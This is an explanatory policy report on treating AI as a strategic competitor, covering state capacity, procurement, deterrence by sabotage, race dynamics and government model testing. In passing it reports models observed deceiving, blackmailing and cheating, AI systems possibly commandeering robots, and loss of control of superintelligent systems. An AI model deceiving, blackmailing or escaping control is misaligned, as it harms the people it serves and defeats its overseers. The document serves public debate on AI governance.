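# Can governments treat AI as a strategic competitor? Institutions, procurement and industrial strategy

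## What would it mean to treat AI as a strategic competitor?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which used to need human thought, such as writing, programming or analysing images. The systems that matter most to governments today are general-purpose models, which companies train on very large amounts of data to handle many kinds of task. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of these at a given time. The companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called *frontier laboratories*.

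Training and running a model both take *compute*, which means chips, data centres and electricity. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that building an original cutting-edge system takes large computing resources, while actors with much less can use a system somebody else has trained. The difference matters most for an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough compute can run such a model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

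Most governments have treated AI like other products. Firms build and sell it, and regulators step in when something goes wrong. Official language has started to change. When the American intelligence agencies published their annual list of threats in March 2026, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (Defense One, 2026) noted that the agencies increasingly described AI in strategic terms as well as technical ones.

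A strategic competitor is an actor or force whose growing capability could reduce a state's security or freedom of action, and which the state therefore watches and plans for continuously. It need not be hostile, so a friendly neighbour with a fast-growing navy qualifies. The term is not an established one for AI, and its use in this sense has no particular originator.

### Rivalry through AI, and AI as a rival

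Treating AI as a strategic competitor can mean that rival states compete through AI, or that AI systems and the firms that run them are themselves actors whose capability and aims may diverge from the state's. Official documents nearly always use the phrase in the first sense. The Department of Defense's *2018 National Defense Strategy Summary* called China "a strategic competitor" and ranked competition between states above terrorism as the main concern of American security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, set the aim of "technical overmatch against our adversaries and strategic competitors". The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), in its Annual Threat Assessment, judged China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that China aims to displace the United States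 as the leader by 2030.

The historical case for worrying about rivalry through AI rests on earlier general-purpose technologies. CNAS compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to any single weapon, and recalled that Britain's early lead in the First Industrial Revolution let it pull away from France and Prussia. But invention alone did not always bring the advantage. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier and at first treated it as a base for spotter planes to support its battleships. The United States and Japan, less attached to existing practice, saw that it was a floating airfield. A state may therefore host the world's best laboratories and still lose ground to one that makes better use of what they produce.

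The same documents mention AI as a rival only in passing. The intelligence agencies' assessment has one sentence on the need for humans to "maintain control of the machines" and another on reducing the risks of AI autonomy before wide deployment, but most of its AI section concerns chips, military uses and foreign competition. The White House memorandum goes further on firms. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company, including American suppliers, and no adversary can block, disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which soldiers depend. The background was a dispute between the government and Anthropic. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) described it as a struggle over whether corporations or the state should set the limits on use.

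What a government should do depends on which meaning it adopts. If the problem is rivalry between states, officials should help a strong domestic laboratory grow. If the problem is AI itself as a rival, they should also monitor that laboratory, and more closely as it grows. Limits on chip exports may hold back another country, but they don't give a government more control over AI systems at home. Testing and contract terms give it more of that control but don't hold back other countries. A government could do well against foreign rivals and not notice that it was controlling AI badly at home, because its officials were measuring only the foreign competition.

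### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a well-known argument for seeing AI as a rival in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of what he calls powerful AI. He asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what they should report as the national security adviser of a major state.

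The scenario has three sets of assumptions.

- **Number.** The country has 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. Behind the figure is a claim about hardware: the compute that trains a model can afterwards run millions of copies of it, and Amodei expects computing clusters of about 2027 to be large enough. The copies can work separately or together.
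- **Speed.** His definition of powerful AI has each copy working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In the scenario he mentions "hundreds of times", then gives the country ten mental actions for every one of ours. The figures do not quite agree, but the argument needs only the lowest of them. He also grants that laboratories, factories and other people's software may slow the copies down.
- **Motives.** He leaves these open. The inhabitants may be completely obedient, or they may have aims that humans would find alien.

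Amodei then lists what would worry him as the adviser. The country might be hostile and strong enough to dominate everyone else. It might follow orders like a nation of mercenaries, so that terrorists could use some of its people. A dictator or a company might control it and use it to seize power. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in a few hands. Last, rapid technological change might unsettle societies in unplanned ways. He thinks a competent official's report would probably include the words "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever".

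Only the worry about a hostile country requires AI systems to have dangerous aims of their own. An official who finds rebellious machines far-fetched still has to consider the other four worries. Amodei takes a middle position on motives. He rejects the view that training must lead AI systems to seek power, because he thinks it treats a loose argument about incentives as a proof. He also rejects the view that models will just do as they are told, citing deception, blackmail and cheating that researchers have observed. He argues that AI systems could act in the physical world without bodies of their own, because they could take over existing robots and because people already do a lot for others they have never met.

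The thought experiment depends on suppositions about AI's capability and timing. Amodei writes that powerful AI might be one to two years away or considerably further off, and that he does not mean to convey certainty or even likelihood. Some of this caution was missing from the coverage. *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, a Fortune article (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), ran under a headline that credited every AI cluster with the brainpower of 50 million Nobel laureates.

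The analogy also has a weakness that matters for policy, because a state has far more leverage over the AI it hosts than over a foreign country. A country has its own territory and army, and outsiders cannot switch it off, whereas copies of a model run in data centres that stand on some state's soil, draw on its electricity grid and belong to a company within reach of its courts. To use this leverage, the state must know what is running where and be able to act in time. Its leverage is weaker over open-weight models, since copies may run in many jurisdictions at once, and over systems it depends on, since it will hesitate to turn them off.

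In the essay, Amodei treats AI companies as a danger in their own right. He ranks them fourth among the actors who might misuse powerful AI, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic states with large data centres. He writes that companies have the data centres, models and expertise, and that the main things they lack are a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He has an obvious interest here, and Quartz read the essay partly as a positioning statement by a man helping to lead the gold rush he warns about. Some of his remedies, such as refusing to sell advanced chips to China and supplying AI to democratic governments, would also suit his company, though that does not make him wrong. An adviser would need other evidence to judge such essays.

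### The consumer approach and the strategic approach

The consumer-technology approach treats AI as a product that people buy. The state sets product rules, protects consumers, keeps markets competitive and provides a remedy after harm. The strategic approach starts from the state's own aims and resources. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) defines a strategy as a "concrete, realistic plan" that connects ends with means, and says it must begin with an accurate assessment of what one wants and which tools one has. A consumer regulator does not need such a plan, because its job is to enforce rules for buyers and sellers.

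| | Consumer-technology approach | Strategic approach |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the product safe, and does the firm sell it honestly? | How does this capability change what the state can do, or what others can do to it? |
| Information | Complaints, company disclosures, court cases | Continuous assessment through the state's own tests and intelligence work |
| Timing | Mostly after harm | Before harm, and again whenever capability changes |
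| Planning | Priorities for enforcement | Contingency plans for an attack, a stolen model or a lost supplier |
| Supply | Left to the market, with competition law to keep it open | Secured supply: several vendors, firm contract rights, compute within reach |
| Access by others | Open to any lawful customer | Denial to adversaries: export limits, protection against theft |
| Spare capacity | A cost to avoid | Reserves of people and compute |

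Suppose a company releases a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write the code to exploit them, with little human help. Under the consumer approach, the release is lawful, though officials may check whether the company advertised the model honestly and handled personal data properly. A few weeks later, criminals use the model to attack a hospital. The police look for the criminals, the hospital considers a lawsuit, and a regulator asks whether the developer took reasonable care. Perhaps two years later, there is a fine and a new product rule. This approach works well for a faulty toaster, because the harm is small, visible and easy to compensate, and the regulator learns from each case, but it works badly if the first serious case is an attack on a power grid.

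Under the strategic approach, work starts before a model's release. Government testers measure what the model can do, and intelligence analysts estimate how soon a foreign laboratory or an open-weight model will match it. The makers of important software get early access to repair flaws, and the operators of hospitals and grids get a plan for the months before repairs are complete. Security agencies help the company guard the model against theft. Defence agencies arrange to use the model themselves, with a second supplier in case the first withdraws. The order of these steps is critical if the developer intends to publish the weights, because after publication the government can no longer keep the model from rivals and must rely mostly on early testing and repair.

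This has drawbacks. Honest security researchers may wait longer for a useful tool, officials gain influence over what a private firm may release, and all of it rests on a judgement about harm that has not yet occurred. Some critics add that thinking in terms of rivalry encourages haste, and CNAS warned in 2018 of a race to the bottom on safety. The strategic approach also does not settle whether AI should advance quickly or slowly. In its August 2026 science and technology strategy, the White House maintains that resilience "cannot mean halting technological progress", according to the summary in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026).

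A state can combine both approaches, as the United States did in 2026. On 2 June, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. The purpose is strategic, but the framework is voluntary, so the government sees only what developers agree to show it. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord is one page long and creates no enforceable federal requirement, according to *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, an account of a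 critical commentary by the Indian news agency IANS. Also on 29 September, the president ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence. Most of the items in the right-hand column of the table would take longer and cost more than this change of name.

### Five tests of state capacity

*State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on its staff, money, legal powers, information and coordination. For AI, it helps to divide this capacity into information, staff and organisation, purchasing, productive base, and speed. The White House memorandum of June 2026 illustrates all five, with tasks under each heading. It is evidence of what the American government thinks it needs, but it does not show that anyone has carried out those tasks.

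**Information.** A government with good information would know what the leading domestic models can do, including those not yet on sale, without relying on developers' word. It would also know roughly how far ahead or behind foreign systems were and where the large concentrations of compute were. The memorandum instructs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, and it calls for standard testing methods. Frequent updates matter as much as access, because the technology changes within months. The intelligence agencies' public threat assessment appears only once a year, so its account of AI is out of date for much of that time.

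**Staff and organisation.** To pass this test, a government would need enough staff who can interpret the information it receives and question a laboratory's engineers on equal terms. It would also need someone with the authority to settle disagreements between departments. The memorandum has fifteen addressees, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director, which suggests how much coordination is involved. It encourages special pay and hiring powers and calls for a "Strategic Reserve" of outside experts available to the government when needed.

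**Purchasing.** *Procurement* is the process by which a government buys goods and services. A government that did it well could give its staff a new model soon after the public had it, buy from more than one supplier, and keep a system running during a dispute with the vendor. The memorandum acknowledges a "capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce, and gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing to close it. Buying licences will not be enough. The Niskanen Center's *AI in Government* argues that AI tools bring only limited gains where compulsory sign-offs from several offices, old computer systems and paper documents remain in place. Slow adoption can also become a security problem. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that a federal government that falls too far behind the private sector will be unable to respond to dangers that AI creates.

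A state's **productive base** is the chips, data centres, electricity and firms it can count on, whether it or a dependable ally owns or hosts them. A government with a sufficient base could keep its essential AI systems working if a foreign supplier or government cut it off. Few governments could be sure of that, because only a few regions design and make the most advanced chips, as the U.S. Intelligence Community notes. The memorandum calls for a plan for secure government computing facilities, "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning money that Congress has yet to grant.

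**Speed.** *Policy lag* is the time between a change in the world and the effect of the government's response to it. A fast government would notice a new capability, decide what to do and have the measure working while the capability was still new. Speed depends on the other four parts, but a state could have all of them and still act too late. Most of the memorandum's deadlines fall 90 or 120 days after 5 June 2026, on 3 September and 3 October, which is quick for a large bureaucracy. But many of these deadlines are for policies, plans and reviews. Even if a roadmap for a computing facility is delivered on time in September, the facility must still be funded and built.

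## Is this the right way for governments to see AI?

The case for treating AI as a strategic competitor has several steps, and people who accept some of them reject others.

1. AI may soon change how much power states have, compared with each other and with actors inside their borders.
2. Markets will not supply security against this by themselves.
3. A government needs years to build the capacity to respond.
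4. A government should therefore start before the evidence is complete.

*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for building government capacity early, starts from similar assumptions. Its argument requires only a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A possibility is easier to defend than a forecast, and states routinely prepare for possibilities, for example by keeping armies when they expect no invasion. But a possibility alone is a poor reason for a measure that is very expensive or dangerous in itself.

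### Does AI change national power?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that it will. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their subject is *superintelligence*, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that capable AI agents turn capital into labour. A country that can run more of them gains something like a larger skilled workforce, so access to chips starts to matter as population once did. They also raise the possibility of AI weapons that would give a state either "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, or a "strategic monopoly", in which it could also neutralise their nuclear weapons. AI that located every hidden submarine would be a step towards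 a monopoly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it. New methods may arrive quickly, but organisations take a long time to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, the productivity gains from electric motors were hard to find, until factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

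The argument is stronger for the economy than for security. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. In May 2026 they added, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A criminal could use a new model against a hospital within a week, even though the hospital may need ten years to reorganise its work around AI.

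Slow adoption can also shift power between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that countries differ widely in how well they spread innovations through their economies, and that this greatly affects their power. A guest interviewed by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez saw the military contest with China as an "adoption competition" between organisations rather than an arms race in spending, because AI accounts for roughly 1% of the American defence budget.

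Others think the normal view gets the stakes wrong. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that it does not follow from AI's gradual impact that AI resembles earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, admires Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but points out that if AI learned to improve itself, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage in global power. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks it is already clear that AI is reordering what determines military power. Both camps accept that AI can change what cyberattackers are able to do, but they disagree about whether it will shift economic and military power within a few years.

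### Would markets provide the security?

Competition sometimes rewards safety. Narayanan and Kapoor find that among self-driving car companies, Waymo, the most cautious, did best, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. They think safety partly explains the difference. But they list other industries, such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Social media is a harder case, because researchers still dispute which harms it causes.

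National security resembles the bad cases. A laboratory could reduce the risk of thieves stealing a dangerous model, but it has little reason to pay for this because it would bear little of the loss if they used the model against someone else's power grid. The grid's operator has every reason to fix weaknesses in its software, but the software's maker may have gone out of business, or the operator may be unable to stop the system to install a repair. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting delay in repairs "patch lag" and say it can last years or even decades.

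This is a good argument for some kind of government action, but ordinary regulation might be enough. A legislature could make laboratories liable for careless security and require grid operators to replace old software without calling anything a strategic competitor. The strategic approach adds the most when the attacker is a foreign state, because no court can make that state pay damages and no company can deter it.

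### Should governments start before the evidence is complete?

People disagree much less about how long government capacity takes to build. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to defend society through *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their 2026 essay, they write that this requires legislation, money, cooperation between agencies, early warning systems and help for the schools and hospitals that cannot defend themselves. They think decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have left the American government bad at such work. Presidential orders are much faster, which is partly why they tempt people who want quick results.

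The main dispute is over what governments should do early. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore prefer measures such as more technical experts in government, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

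They set a higher bar for what they call extraordinary interventions. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts an activity because of harm that hasn't happened yet but is expected, if it burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or if it bypasses the normal process of government. Voluntary testing before a model's release ranks low on this scale, while requiring a licence for every new model would rank high. They also ask supporters of strong measures to say in advance how far they would go.

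Kapoor and Narayanan's caution about early restriction is also risky, because a government that waits for proof that AI can help someone make a pathogen may get that proof from an outbreak. They grant that precaution is sometimes justified, and the measures they prefer also need funding before the harm occurs. In practice, they accept the case for early preparation and object mainly to early restriction.

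### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a strategy of deterring rival states, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and strengthening the economy and armed forces. The deterrence part, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), is the most original. A state racing towards superintelligence might lose control of the system, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and be able to dominate them. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, so the state should expect them to try.

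The rivals could begin by spying on the laboratory's staff and then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence and think it already describes the position of the AI powers. To make it more stable, they propose that states agree on the ladder of escalation, place data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

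A "destabilising" AI project is harder to recognise than a missile launch. A rival must decide from incomplete intelligence whether a training run will produce a better office assistant or give its owner a strategic monopoly. Striking too early may start a war over a harmless project, but the threat is useless if the rival waits too long. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves class defining thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems", which have no final solution.

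Their plan to deny AI to terrorists depends on controlling chips, which they compare to enriched uranium because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. They cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its performance on standard tests. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the basic techniques are widely known and that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If so, chip controls would delay terrorists by only a few months, and governments would gain little unless they used that time to repair software and improve defences.

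### The Manhattan Project proposal

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a bolder proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the military's highest priority rating, "DX", for the things AI needs. The report made 32 recommendations in all, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

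In Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, AI policy writer Dean Ball explained that the rating would not let the government seize private property, but would put it first in line for every Nvidia chip, electrical transformer and other item it judged necessary. Ball found no justification for any of this in a document of nearly 800 pages. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in it, and he suspected that someone had inserted the idea to see how the public would react. Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, also noted the lack of any specific investment strategy. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence "threadbare".

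Ball raised practical questions, such as who would choose between the laboratories' different technical approaches and whether their many foreign employees could take part. He also doubted the comparison with the atomic bomb. Armies need electricity and computers for almost everything they do, but nobody would have organised the development of electricity as a secret project to build a handful of weapons. And the United States might not win a government-run race, since China could perhaps build power supplies faster and gather its chips in one place.

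Hendrycks and colleagues take superintelligence as seriously as the commission does, but they reject the plan because they expect rivals to act against it. They argue that satellites could easily spot the facility, missiles could reach it, and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the commission's own assumptions to argue against the plan. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a race invites war with a frightened rival. They also warn that a race risks losing control of the system and undermining liberal democracy at home.

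Katzke and Futerman also think the race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma* rather than a *prisoner's dilemma*, which would make cooperation achievable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can put much faith in the other's promise of restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it fears the other will. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium implausible, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. Leaders have little reason to stop if they are sure they can win the race and control the result, but a strong reason if they think the winner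 might also die.

Someone can reject a Manhattan Project for AI and still call for action. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*, Ball (2026) and a co-author from the other party, who had each guided AI policy under a president, warned that the country still lacked a strong plan against AI's dangers.

### The security dilemma

A *security dilemma* arises when one state's defensive measures, such as protecting its data centres, look offensive to another state, which then responds in ways that leave both less safe.

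1. State A fears that a rival will attack its largest data centre, so it starts to build the next one deep underground. It only wants to protect the site.
2. State B sees the digging on satellite images. It cannot tell what the computers will do, and the same concrete would protect medical research or a project to dominate B.
3. B considers what it stands to lose. Today it could disable a dangerous project in A, but after the bunker opens it could not.
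4. B begins its own bunker and hides malicious code in A's power grid, so that it keeps some means of attack. Some of its generals want to strike before A finishes.
5. A discovers the code and takes it as proof that it was right to dig. It speeds up the AI project and cuts the time for safety tests.

Neither state planned an attack, but both are now in more danger. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, so the tempting period in step 4 could last for years. They consider underground data centres impractical, but warn that even rumours of one could cause alarm.

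Nuclear powers had the same problem with missile defences. A state with good enough defences could strike first and survive the retaliation, so even a defensive system could threaten its rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit these systems in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a similar understanding about fortified data centres.

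They want laboratories to guard their models against terrorists, but stronger security also keeps out the foreign spies whose access is supposed to make deterrence work. Inspections could resolve this conflict if states agreed to them. They suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets, though they call the idea speculative.

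Governments can take many useful measures without making other countries easier to attack. They can test domestic models for dangerous abilities, repair hospital software and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are of this kind. The fact that bunkers and superweapons are provocative is not a good reason to reject the whole strategic approach.

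But cyber defence is harmless only if the government uses its discoveries for defence. When an AI system finds a flaw in widely used software, its owner can repair the flaw or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. NonZero Newsletter described how former American officials reacted to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. One spoke of building an American lead in AI, and another wanted the country's "offensive cyberoperators" to extend their advantage. A rival that hears this will not assume American testing is purely defensive. Publishing repairs that anyone can install, including the rival's hospitals, would be more convincing than a statement of good intentions.

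### Who gains from the language of rivalry?

Companies can use fear of a foreign rival to ask for public money and to resist rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes this objection in *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on national AI policies. The collection warns that governments take on the risk while private firms, most of them American, collect the returns. For instance, a public American programme to give researchers computing power invited AI companies to donate some of the resources, which keeps researchers dependent on the same firms. Max von Thun found that the wish for "European champions" had in some cases led policymakers to undermine rules in the EU's AI Act. The institute also questions whether AI deserves priority at all, since a government that buys educational software may have less money for school lunches.

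Some commentators use rivalry as an argument against rules. J. Michael Waller, an analyst at the Center for Security Policy, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* (2025) that the United States could no longer risk preventive restraints or licences for AI developers, which he called "normal things in normal times". Companies also present AI as a security issue. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior security officials, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write that AI will reshape the balance of power. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who defended the Manhattan Project proposal to Reuters, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir.

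A company that stands to gain from calling AI strategic may still be right, and officials can check whether it accepts the duties that follow from its claim. If AI matters enough to national security to deserve subsidies and priority access to electricity, its developers should also accept inspections, strict protection against theft and limits on whom they may supply. A company that seeks the benefits but opposes such rules is not applying its own claim consistently. Security arguments can support regulation. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, reject the hands-off approach as incoherent from a national security point of view. But officials need information from sources other than the companies to check whether a company accepts these duties.

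### Civil liberties and consumer protection

Another objection is that treating AI as a security matter pushes aside other concerns. The White House memorandum of June 2026 replaced a Biden-era one, NSM-25. The privacy group EPIC said in its statement *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the older memorandum came with a framework that banned certain uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for others and set minimum safeguards. EPIC found no such framework in the new one. It also objected to a passage about the privacy and liberties of "American citizens", because the law protects many noncitizens too.

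Economic harms may get less attention too. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, complained in the Washington Examiner piece *AI should be a first-tier public policy issue* that the race with China gets plenty of discussion while the loss of junior jobs gets little. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power deserve more attention than catastrophes.

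The older memorandum, NSM-25, was a national security document that also protected rights, so governments can pursue security and protect rights together if they choose to. A consumer agency can keep investigating fraud while a defence agency tests models. Protections are at greater risk when they compete with security measures for legislative time, or when secrecy keeps courts and journalists from seeing how an agency uses AI.

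Security officials can also be wrong about what security requires. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read all private messages, because it feared that criminals would hide behind encryption. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce, which would have been easier to attack if the government had succeeded.

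### Which conclusions depend on which competitor?

Much of this disagreement comes from the two meanings of "competitor". In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A measure that helps in one race can do damage in the other.

| Measure | If the competitor is a rival state | If the competitor is AI or the firms that run it |
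|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project for AGI | Makes sense only if AGI would be decisive and rivals could not stop the project | Brings the danger closer |
| Subsidies for domestic laboratories | Strengthen the state's side | Strengthen an actor that the state must watch |
| Chip export controls | May slow the rival | Do little about systems at home |
| Threats to sabotage foreign projects | May deter a bid for dominance | May stop a dangerous project abroad, but not one at home |
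| Compulsory tests of domestic models | Useful, though officials may skip them to save time | Essential |
| Agreements with rivals | Worthwhile if each side can verify them | Worth more, because a loss of control anywhere could harm everyone |
| Software repair and biosecurity | Useful | Useful |

Some proposals try to serve both aims. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a "Freedom of Action Strategy" meant to secure American advantage and ensure that humanity survives with control over its future. It calls for tools to understand frontier systems at home and abroad, ways to verify international agreements, and officials with the expertise to regulate AI. A government could use all of these against either kind of competitor. The two aims conflict when a safety test would delay a laboratory only slightly ahead of a foreign one, and a government needs to decide beforehand which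 comes first.

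## How do governments find out what the most capable AI systems can do?

A government has to know what the newest models can do, whether it wants its laboratories to beat foreign rivals or wants to keep those laboratories under control. Developers know first because they can use a model inside the company before anyone outside has seen it. Until outsiders have access, officials know only what the developer chooses to tell or show them.

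Officials can test models themselves, read what developers publish, use legal powers to demand information, gather intelligence, or collect incident reports, but all of these methods leave gaps.

### What each source of information misses

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. A tester might give a model a program with a known security flaw, then record how often the model finds the flaw and how much help it needs. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester using the commercial version of a model may measure its refusals instead of its abilities. When CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced new testing agreements in May 2026, it said that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards.

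A model that passes such a test has the ability, but one that fails might still do better with a more patient user who has better tools. Results also go out of date. Pozniak and Sania (2026) write about AI in diplomacy in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, but some of their warnings apply to any government tester: companies update their models, developers learn to do well on particular tests, and test questions leak into training data. They recommend testing repeatedly rather than relying on a single strong result.

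Developers publish *system cards*, documents that describe a model's tests and known risks. These cost the government nothing, but the company decides what goes into them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (September 2026) argued that safety claims still relied entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies had picked. This is slightly overstated, since governments also run their own tests, but in Britain and the United States they need the developer's consent to test a model before release.

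A government with a legal power to demand information doesn't need the developer's consent. The United States briefly had such a power under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even a strong power is of limited use to officials who don't know what to ask for, and it is hard to enforce against a company with no business in the country.

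Intelligence agencies can gather information about AI laboratories outside their government's legal reach. They may be the only source on a foreign laboratory's unreleased models and plans, though any government can download and test foreign open-weight models without their help. American agencies face strict legal limits on collecting information about American companies, so they are least useful for learning about American laboratories, which matter most.

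Incident reports cover what AI systems do outside tests. Governments receive them only after the event, and only if somebody noticed it, recognised that an AI system was involved and reported it. Pozniak and Sania point out that suppliers have commercial reasons to keep failures quiet and that states prefer not to reveal where they use AI.

### The testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best public record as a tester. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. This evidence is imperfect because CAISI does some of its work in classified settings and may report privately. AISI also has closer links to the rest of its government than CAISI does. Its chief technology officer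 advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. However, AISI has no regulatory powers, and an American company that stopped cooperating would not be breaking British law.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. NIST now calls it CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with the president's September order on terminology.

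CAISI has broad access to models on paper. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024 and renegotiated their terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta had not signed by 24 June, when the White House was still urging it to, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The Tom's Hardware article overlooked Meta when it concluded that every major American frontier laboratory now took part.

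CAISI is short of money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts its funding nearer $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology. This difference explains why comparisons with Britain's AISI vary. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports eight times the funding. Both comparisons imply that AISI receives roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

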